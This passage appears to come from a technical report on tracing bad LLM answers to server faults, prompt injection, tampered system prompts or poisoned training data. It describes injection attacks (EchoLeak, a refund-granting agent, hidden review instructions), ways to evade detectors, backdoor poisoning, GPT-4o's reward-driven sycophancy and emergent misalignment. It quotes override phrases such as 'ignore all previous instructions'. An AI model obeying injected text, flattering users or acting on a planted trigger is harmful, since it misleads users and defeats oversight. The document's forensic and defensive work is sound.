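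This variation arises because a reply depends partly on the requests other users send to the server, which a single user can't see as a pattern or control, so the replies look random. The server would give the same replies again if all its users sent exactly the same requests at the same moments. Programmers often blame the variation on a GPU's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Horace He of Thinking Machines found that this is not the reason. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. The variation also occurs on TPUs and ordinary processors.

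Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly replies diverge by giving a small Llama model 350 requests one at a time, and then again under a normal load. The two replies to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens, but once a single token differed, the rest diverged almost immediately. Completely different replies to the same request are therefore weak evidence of a bug.

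The first token that differs is more informative. If rounding alone caused the difference, the two candidate tokens should have had nearly equal probabilities, which an engineer can check by recomputing them on a healthy server. A Thai greeting in an English reply would fail that check.

Several groups have since built on Thinking Machines' fixed order of additions or looked for faster alternatives. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the widely used serving software SGLang adopted the fixed order. Requiring repeatable answers can slow a server a lot. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests running together, but only about 415 for all eleven when one of them required a repeatable answer.

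The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed and then rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests have no mismatches, and requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant while the model writes. This gave repeatable answers and handled 15% to 324% more work than servers that add numbers in a fixed order. Answers are guaranteed to repeat only with the same chips, the same software and the same division of the model among the chips. If an engineer replays a request on a different kind of chip and gets a different answer, the change of chip may be the only cause.

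Servers with repeatable outputs should also make some bugs easier to find. Anthropic's token-selection bug depended on the batch size, so it could appear and disappear as the load changed, as harmless rounding differences do. With a constant batch size, a bug of this kind should appear either consistently or not at all.

### Chips that miscalculate

Sometimes the software and settings are correct but a chip gets a calculation wrong without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The cause is often a defect in the silicon. The fault may show up only with certain numbers, at a certain voltage or temperature, or after months of use, so a faulty chip can pass its tests. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta was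 training Llama 3, and were reported every week or two while Google was training Gemini.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, deliberately flipped bits (a 0 to a 1 or the reverse) while small language models were running on an Nvidia chip. On average, one flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. It changed the highest bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, and so multiplied the value by 2¹²⁸. Flips in that position silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with fewer than 1% for the lowest bits. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters, and larger ones were usually less affected, so the rates for big commercial models may well be lower.

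Error-correcting memory can repair many single-bit flips, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that some GPUs and some parts of a chip lack full protection. Meta therefore tests every machine for faulty hardware during maintenance, which takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet, and runs very short tests alongside normal work, which takes only days. It also looks for software exceptions that point to one processor core. Small errors are especially hard to trace once a language model is serving users, and Meta reports that the search can involve hundreds of engineers.

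A defective chip should produce bad answers that cluster on one server. They needn't start with a software deployment, and rolling back the software won't stop them, but taking the server out of service will. A bit that flips once, for example because a particle strikes the chip, is harder to diagnose. When an engineer replays the request, the answer is fine, and nothing distinguishes the error from an ordinary model error.

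### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

The first change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change.

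The second was a bug in code meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache recently used conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but delete them after a period of inactivity. From March 26, if a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to drop the old reasoning once, since the conversation was no longer in the cache. Instead, it dropped the reasoning again on every later turn of that session.

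The model kept working with less and less of the record of why it had started. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and its choice of tools puzzling. Each deletion also stopped the request from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. When the company later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

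The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more, no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Anthropic added the line on April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code that day could reasonably have blamed the new model.

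Anthropic tested whether the prompt or the new model's training was at fault by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests. In one test, a single line lowered the results of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3%. Opus 4.6 had not changed, so the new model's training could not explain the older model's drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic ruled out the API and the servers behind it as the cause early on, but did not explain how. The causes it found support that conclusion, because all three were changes that affected what Claude Code sent to the API: a lower effort setting, an instruction to discard reasoning and an extra line of text. Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code or the related products, were not affected. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the models were not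 to blame and that the problems were in the "harness", or scaffolding.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, judged that these symptoms closely matched the postmortem, though Anthropic had not confirmed every claim. Her files showed the symptoms well but could not settle the cause, since shallower reasoning could come from a lower effort setting or a different model.

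### Was it deliberate?

In both years, some users suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose. Willison (2025) mentions accusations that the company was trying to save money on running its models. Anthropic denied this in both postmortems, writing in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

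The technical details of the 2025 faults make the denial plausible. It is hard to see how sending short requests to servers built for very long ones, or putting Thai words into English replies, would have saved money. The approximate method of choosing tokens was meant to save computing time, but Anthropic had not expected it to affect quality.

The 2026 denial is narrower than it may sound. Anthropic did not change the model, but it lowered the default effort knowing that quality would drop somewhat. It said the main reason was long waits, and that medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. Users who sensed that the company had traded quality for speed were right about that change, even if they were wrong about the other two. Technical records can make the cause of a drop in quality quite clear, but users still have to trust the company's account of its motive.

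### Signs that point to an operational error

If answers get worse just after a deployment, the deployment is an obvious place to look, but the underlying bug may be older than the rise in complaints. Complaints jumped on August 29, 2025, after the load-balancing change, when the routing bug was already more than three weeks old. Reversing only the load-balancing change would probably have brought the misrouted share back to around 0.8% without fixing the bug. A deployment can also include both a new model and a new setting, as it did with Opus 4.7, and then a team can't tell a model failure from an operational error by timing alone.

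When the same model answers badly on some servers or in some products but well on others, its weights are an unlikely cause. For example, the two TPU bugs didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex, and the 2026 faults affected Claude Code but not developers who used the API directly. To see such patterns, a company has to record the server, chip type, software version and settings for each request.

A cluster of bad answers on one server doesn't rule out an attack, because an intruder who altered that server's files would produce the same pattern. Engineers should also check that the files match the approved release and that a known employee made the change.

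If a fault disappears after a rollback, its cause is more likely to be operational, but the result is harder to interpret when several faults overlap. When Anthropic reversed the configuration behind the corrupted output on September 2, the other two bugs were still active. Anyone who expected all the complaints to stop would have wrongly concluded that the rollback had failed. Tracking each symptom separately works better, for example by counting replies with unexpected Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic has since added a test for such characters to its deployment process.

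## Was it a hallucination, or did something in the input steer the model?

If the servers and settings were in order, the investigator next checks the model's input. They rebuild the full context of the bad answer, rerun it many times and count how often the false statement recurs. They then remove one document or message at a time and count again. If the false statement disappears when a particular passage is removed, that passage caused it. A statement that keeps appearing through every removal probably came from the model.

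### The removal test

Suppose the shop has saved the context of a conversation in which its assistant gave the wrong bank account. It contains eight retrieved passages, including the genuine page with the shop's bank details and a notice headed "new bank details". An engineer runs each version 200 times, with these invented results:

| Context | Replies with the wrong number, out of 200 |
|---|---|
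| Complete | 41 |
| Without the notice | 0 |
| Without the genuine page | 187 |
| Without any one of the other six passages | 35 to 47 |
| Without all eight passages | 0 |

The account number clearly comes from the notice, although the model usually uses the genuine page when it has both. With all the passages removed, the model may make up account numbers, so the engineer has to count only answers that contain the exact number from the incident. If the model had made up the original number, the digits would probably change from run to run, with or without the notice.

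A few good replies after removing a passage prove little, just as they do after a rollback. With the complete context, the model gives the wrong number about one time in five, so if the engineer removes an irrelevant passage, five reruns will still all look fine about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the engineer tests six irrelevant passages this way, there is a 91% chance that at least one will wrongly appear to be the cause. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 22 reruns per passage. Even if none of 200 reruns gives the wrong number, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

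Rebuilding the context can also be difficult, especially for agents, because their tools may respond differently the second time. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated everyday apps. They used no language model, so any differences came from the environment. Only 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every action raised this to 68.

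Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29, the first difference was in the text about when a login token expires, and 24 of those ended in the same database changes and test results as the original. But in one case, the same command got the same reply in two replays and still wrote different data to the database, which someone comparing only the replies would have missed.

### When several passages matter

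Removing passages one at a time fails if two of them contain the same false statement. If the context held a second copy of the shop's notice, the wrong number would still appear after each removal, and the engineer would wrongly blame the model. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid the same instruction in five places in long documents. Only 17% to 21% of the passages that one-at-a-time removal picked out contained any part of the instruction.

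Giving the model each passage on its own takes seconds and worked well in that test, but it misses texts that work only together, such as one that gives Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output it. When Wang and colleagues planted such pairs, this method found 14% of the planted texts.

The Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, can handle both situations. A program adds the passages to an empty context in random order and records how much each one raises the probability of the false answer:

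contribution = P(answer | earlier passages + this one) − P(answer | earlier passages)

The method repeats this with the texts in other orders and averages the credit each one gets. Two copies of a statement then share the credit, and when two texts affect the answer only in combination, each gets credit in the orders where it comes second. On the longest documents, using 20 random orders took more than an hour per answer.

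TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it splits them into eight groups of 25, scores the groups and keeps the best five. It cuts each of those in half, scores the ten smaller groups, keeps the best five, and repeats this until it has five single passages. It runs the search with three scores (the group alone, the effect of removing it, and the Shapley value) and gives each passage the highest one. The Shapley value normally averages how much a group increases the score when groups are added in different orders. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of these increases, since most orders reveal little about a text that works only in combination with others. It found 95% of the texts in the planted pairs.

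Wang and colleagues also prove that the search always finds the responsible texts under two conditions. The investigator must ask for at least as many passages as there are responsible texts, and either any one of those texts must be enough to produce the answer or all of them must be necessary. Real contexts often don't meet the second condition. In the shop, for example, the notice produced the wrong number only some of the time.

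The TracLLM tests with planted false documents show why an investigator also needs a control. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's false answer 68% of the time with three planted documents in the knowledge base. Removing the five texts that TracLLM picked out reduced this to 19%, but the model gave the same false answer 17% of the time even when nobody had planted anything. Some of the apparently successful attacks were therefore probably mistakes that the model would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how likely the model is to give the same answer with no context. If it is likely, the model's own knowledge is at least partly responsible.

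Asking the model which passages it used would be much simpler. In the planted-document tests, 77% to 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited were planted. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, the share fell to between 37% and 55%.

### Tracing with attention weights

A language model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences its processing of the current one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to find which passages influenced an answer, while testing fewer combinations of passages.

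Averaging the attention weights over a whole passage doesn't work very well, because most of the attention goes to a few tokens, often full stops, and the rest is largely noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer, so each of them looks less important. To reduce the number of passages competing with a planted text for attention, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averages each passage's scores over the samples.

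The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Precision is the share of the selected passages that an attacker had planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method selected. Each range covers three datasets.

| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False documents: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
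| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 | 89–96% | 6–9 |

Recall is lower partly because each method could select only five passages, while an instruction that crossed a boundary counted as two.

Companies don't reveal the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues fed GPT-5's answers and their contexts to the small Llama model and used its weights instead. The method still found 92% of the passages with injected instructions. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds. Using Llama's weights shows which passage would have influenced Llama, so it is sensible to confirm the result by removing the passage and rerunning the original model.

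### Looking for instructions

PromptLocate doesn't need the model's answer at all, because it searches the text for signs of an injected prompt. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, describe three steps:

1. The program splits the text wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning.
2. It looks for the earliest point at which the text contains an injected instruction. For this it uses a second model, which it asks to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the second model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably distracted it.
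3. It checks whether the segments after the instruction fit the rest of the text, since attackers often add data for their instruction to work on.

PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per text. One test used 30 products with ten reviews each, three of them malicious. PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. It did much worse on long documents. On one dataset in the AttnTrace paper, about 93% of the tokens it marked were not malicious.

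It would also help the shop little if the planted notice contained only a false account number, because such a notice gives the model no instruction. AttnTrace and TracLLM could still find the notice, but they return the most influential passages for any answer, including a correct one, so someone must first establish that the answer was bad.

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to detect injected instructions. They used 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with injected instructions. On average, the probe missed 1.4% of the injections and raised a false alarm for 0.5% of the clean texts. Even at these low error rates, if only 100 out of a million texts contained an injection, the probe would catch about 99 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. It is more useful after an incident, when an investigator already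 has a reason to suspect a particular context.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about these methods can try to get around them. Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks on PromptLocate, for example by scattering full stops through the injected text or putting the injected data before the injected instruction. The overlap between the text PromptLocate marked and the injected text was still between 0.86 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

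*AttnTrace* reports a test in which a planted text was optimised to produce a false answer while attracting as little of the model's attention as possible. The AttnTrace tool found the text whenever the attack worked. Cutting an instruction into four pieces and spreading them through the document hid it better, and the tool found 77% to 87% of the planted passages. When it selected ten passages instead of five, it found between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the selected passages had not been planted. *AttnTrace* also reports that RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists among the tools for tracing bad answers to documents, perform poorly against split instructions because they judge each text separately.

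These results are encouraging, but the researchers were attacking their own methods. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested existing defences against injections in long contexts and found that they failed systematically. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that examines what caused an agent's tool calls, did much better than its rivals against an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks, though real attackers may have more time.

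### Agents and EchoLeak

When the system is an agent, an investigator also needs to know which step went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision to refund the order.

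Shah's program reruns one step many times, letting the agent continue from there each time. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The program therefore picks the latest step where a rerun still changes the outcome. So far, Shah has checked this only on small artificial examples with a known cause.

Removal tests can also mislead because a harmful action may disappear when the investigator removes legitimate material that the agent needed to get that far (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentTracer*). AgentTracer instead compares each tool call with what the user's request allowed, and uses the agent's logged reasoning to trace unauthorised calls back to the text that prompted them. In logs that mixed successful attacks with 9,000 harmless tool calls, it found the injection's entry point 94% of the time. However, it needs the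 reasoning records and assumes that the attacker hasn't altered the logs.

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the evidence an injection can leave. Researchers at Aim Security worded an email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, so it did not look like an obvious attack on an AI system. Copilot could retrieve the email when the user later asked a question, and its reply contained an image link with confidential data in the address. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

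An investigator would look for the email, a record that Copilot retrieved it, the reply with the strange link, and a request for the link's address in the network logs. If the link disappears when Copilot answers the same question without the email, the email caused it. The link is better evidence of intent than the email's wording, because an honest sender has no obvious reason to make an assistant send company data to an outside server.

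### Measuring hallucination

In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues also published a measure in *Nature*, called semantic entropy, that is meant to detect hallucinations directly. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. The answers are grouped by meaning, and if *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups. Ten replies with ten different account numbers give about 2.3, and ten with the same number give 0. A high value suggests that the model is making something up.

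This measure misses false answers that the model gives consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception in training, it may repeat it every time, and the entropy will be 0, just as it is for a correct answer. The entropy will also be 0 if the planted notice is the only page with an account number and the model copies it faithfully. Entropy can also be above 0 when the model has invented nothing. In the shop's test, the model gave the attacker's number 41 times when it had the complete context. If the other 159 replies gave the genuine number, the entropy is about 0.5 because two pages conflicted.

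Probes can help here because they don't depend on disagreement between answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. With Llama-3.3-70B, their probe gave an invented item a higher hallucination score than a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so the shop couldn't use one on a model it reaches only through another company's service. A probe might also miss the planted number, because the model copied it rather than inventing it.

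A hallucination can also become part of the input. If the assistant invents an account number early in a conversation and repeats it later, a removal test on the later reply will identify a passage that the model wrote itself. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) applies the removal test to such cases. It lists the false statements in an agent's own earlier steps, corrects one while keeping everything before it fixed, and runs the agent from that point several times. If the agent now gets the right answer, that hallucination caused the failure.

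### Responsible text and intent

In 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to mix glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Wang and colleagues gave TracLLM 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind this advice, and it correctly identified the one responsible, which was a joke rather than an attack.

The shop's removal test has the same limit, because last year's help page could have produced the same counts as a planted notice. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding whether an agent's failure came from its prompts, knowledge base, tools or skills, doesn't assume an attacker. It could correctly identify the knowledge base as the source in both cases.

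The wording of an input sometimes helps identify an attack. There is no good reason for a notice about bank details to include "ignore all previous instructions". But someone who plants only a false account number doesn't need any suspicious wording. Even when an injection is obvious, the motive can be disputed. Nikkei found hidden instructions to give positive reviews in papers by researchers from 14 universities, and a co-author of one of the papers defended them as a measure against lazy reviewers who use AI.

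A planted notice and an honest mistake may differ only in provenance, the record of where a document came from and who changed it. The shop can use the removal test to identify the page to investigate, but it still has to check the edit history and the account's owner to learn whether somebody planted it.

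## Was the model itself tampered with, or just badly trained?

Suppose the shop's assistant still gives the same wrong account number after an engineer removes every retrieved document and earlier message. The number must then come from the system prompt or the model itself. The engineer can check the system prompt by reading it. A fault in the model is harder to explain, because training spreads the influence of each example over billions of parameters. Badly chosen training data can also produce behaviour that looks like sabotage.

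### Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who got such a reply to a photo from a dog show, told Newsday (2025) that somebody had clearly hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. The replies also stopped within hours, which fits a changed prompt better than a retrained model.

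Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

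The company did not say who had made the change or why. Gizmodo noted that the statement strongly suggested an insider but did not explicitly call the person an employee, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI had not explained how the change was possible or why nobody noticed it at first. NDTV (2025) quoted a reply in which Grok used the phrase "rogue employee". That reply is very weak evidence, since Grok could have picked up the idea from posts on X. When CNBC asked Grok earlier whether it was programmed to promote the topic, Grok denied it.

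An employee with a political aim, a well-meaning employee who made a clumsy edit and an intruder with a stolen password could all have left the same prompt behind. In February 2025, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the February case was an operational error. The May case might have been an attack, and only xAI's login and review records could settle it. Someone deleted many of Grok's replies, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported, so outsiders lost some of their evidence.

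On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. the night before, which had accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Its engineers tested the effect of removing instructions, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three lines they blamed. The lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

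Other people had blamed a different line, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI added it to the published prompt over the July 4 weekend, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), and removed it on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI also withdrew the old instructions that day and paused Grok's replies that evening, so we can't tell from when the episode ended which instructions were responsible. The timing of its start fits xAI's account somewhat better, because the published line had been in place for at least a day before the worst replies.

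Outsiders could not repeat xAI's tests. Willison found that the first of the three lines was missing from the prompt history xAI had put on GitHub since May. xAI was updating that page by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. He also cited the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could push other companies' models into Nazism. If a few lines were enough to do this to Grok, its training had probably left it with weak safeguards. The July episode would then be both an operational error and a model failure. Hateful posts by users also helped set it off.

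The episode also affected later answers from Grok 4, a newer model. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. xAI fixed this by adding another instruction, which told the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts for its Grok products. But in April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. Readers of a published prompt still have to trust that it is the one in use.

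### GPT-4o's training

In the GPT-4o case, the fault was in the model, and OpenAI had all the records. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

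An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of three new signals scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If one new signal is added with 15% of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher overall, 0.755 to 0.56. If all three are added at 15% each, the main signal keeps only 55% of the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.665. An engineer who tested each new signal separately would not have seen this. The real changes were of different kinds, so their interaction was probably less simple.

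OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

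The rollback supports the conclusion that the update caused the problem, but it removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. OpenAI could have found out more by retraining the model with different changes left out. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions (2³), and the update contained more than three. OpenAI reported no such experiment in its statement, and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Ezell and colleagues use the episode as an example of how little is known about how training choices lead to bad behaviour.

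Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an attacker, since its own staff chose, tested and released the changes. But user ratings come from the public, so an attacker can submit false ones. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback can plant a hidden trigger in a model.

### How little poison is enough

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a word or phrase that sets off behaviour an attacker has trained into a model. Without it, the model behaves normally. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

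In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

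The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. In those experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

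An attacker can easily write 250 web pages but may find it hard to get them into a company's training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives later safety training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, may also take more examples to plant.

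### From a bad answer back to the training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to find poisoned examples after an attack, and tested it on programs that classify images or detect malware. Imagine a model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. The method works as follows:

1. The investigator supplies the misread image, the model and all its training data.
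2. A program groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" one group, which is much faster than retraining without it. If the model still makes the mistake, that group is probably innocent, and the program discards it.
4. It regroups the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can't discard any more.

More than 98.4% of the examples the method picked out were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of all the poisoned ones. Working with groups of examples helps because a single poisoned example has very little effect. An older technique that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on a small image model, and on a larger dataset it had not finished after 15 days on four chips.

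*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method worked less well when the training data was unbalanced. The method is also hard to apply to large language models, because it measures how training examples affect the parameters, and companies rarely keep the records this requires for millions of documents.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, avoid this problem by comparing the meaning of pieces of code. Their tool, CodeTracer, investigates code-completion models that have learned to insert security holes. First, a separate language model describes the unsafe logic in the bad completion. A search program then ranks the training files by how closely any single function in them resembles the bad code. It compares functions rather than whole files because the malicious part may be only a few lines of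 a long file. Finally, the language model checks whether each of the top-ranked files contains the same unsafe logic.

Most of the tests hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false identifications across ten kinds of attack. As with PIShield, though, a small error rate could produce more false alarms than hits. Wrongly flagging one clean file in a thousand would produce 80 false alarms, compared with at most 20 hits.

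*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead uses the model's internal representations, and found poisoned instructions with nearly 100% precision. But 5% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples in that test were poisoned, about 30,000 times the share that was enough to poison Souly and colleagues' largest model.

CodeTracer assumes that a backdoor caused the bad code. Many honest programmers also write insecure code, and their files could match the description just as well. The investigator needs provenance records to tell a planted file from one written carelessly. Shan and colleagues suggest combining their method with such records, which might lead the investigator to a dishonest supplier or a hacked server.

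### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of flawed examples can make a model behave badly on subjects those examples never mention. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

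The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in this version the users asked for it to use in a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone did not cause the hostility. The first model may have learned to act like an assistant that deceives its users, and then acted that way in other conversations.

Investigators could easily mistake this for sabotage. A company that fine-tunes a model on badly reviewed code and then finds it praising tyrants may suspect that someone planted political texts in the data. A search for such texts would find nothing, and investigators might conclude that the attacker had hidden the evidence. A tool like CodeTracer would also fail, because the hostile answers don't resemble the insecure code. Methods that measure how training examples affected the model have a better chance of finding the cause. *Data attribution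 of emergent misalignment with persona features* looks for the responsible examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites that paper in its own work on tracing lost safety to training data.

Tampering can also be mistaken for bad training. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that appeared only after a trigger, and the model was hostile only when the trigger was present. An attacker could therefore cause emergent misalignment on purpose, using training data that looks like ordinary bad code.

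### Checking the weights and looking for triggers

The simplest way to check whether someone changed the model after training is to compare the weights on the server with a signed copy of the released version. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compares it with the hash of the signed copy. If the two match, nobody has altered the file since the company signed it. But a poisoned model passes this check if the company signed it without knowing it was poisoned.

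Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. An investigator who knows what bad behaviour to look for can test the checkpoints in order to see when it began, which narrows down the training data to examine. Comparing the weights of two checkpoints is less informative, because ordinary training also changes them.

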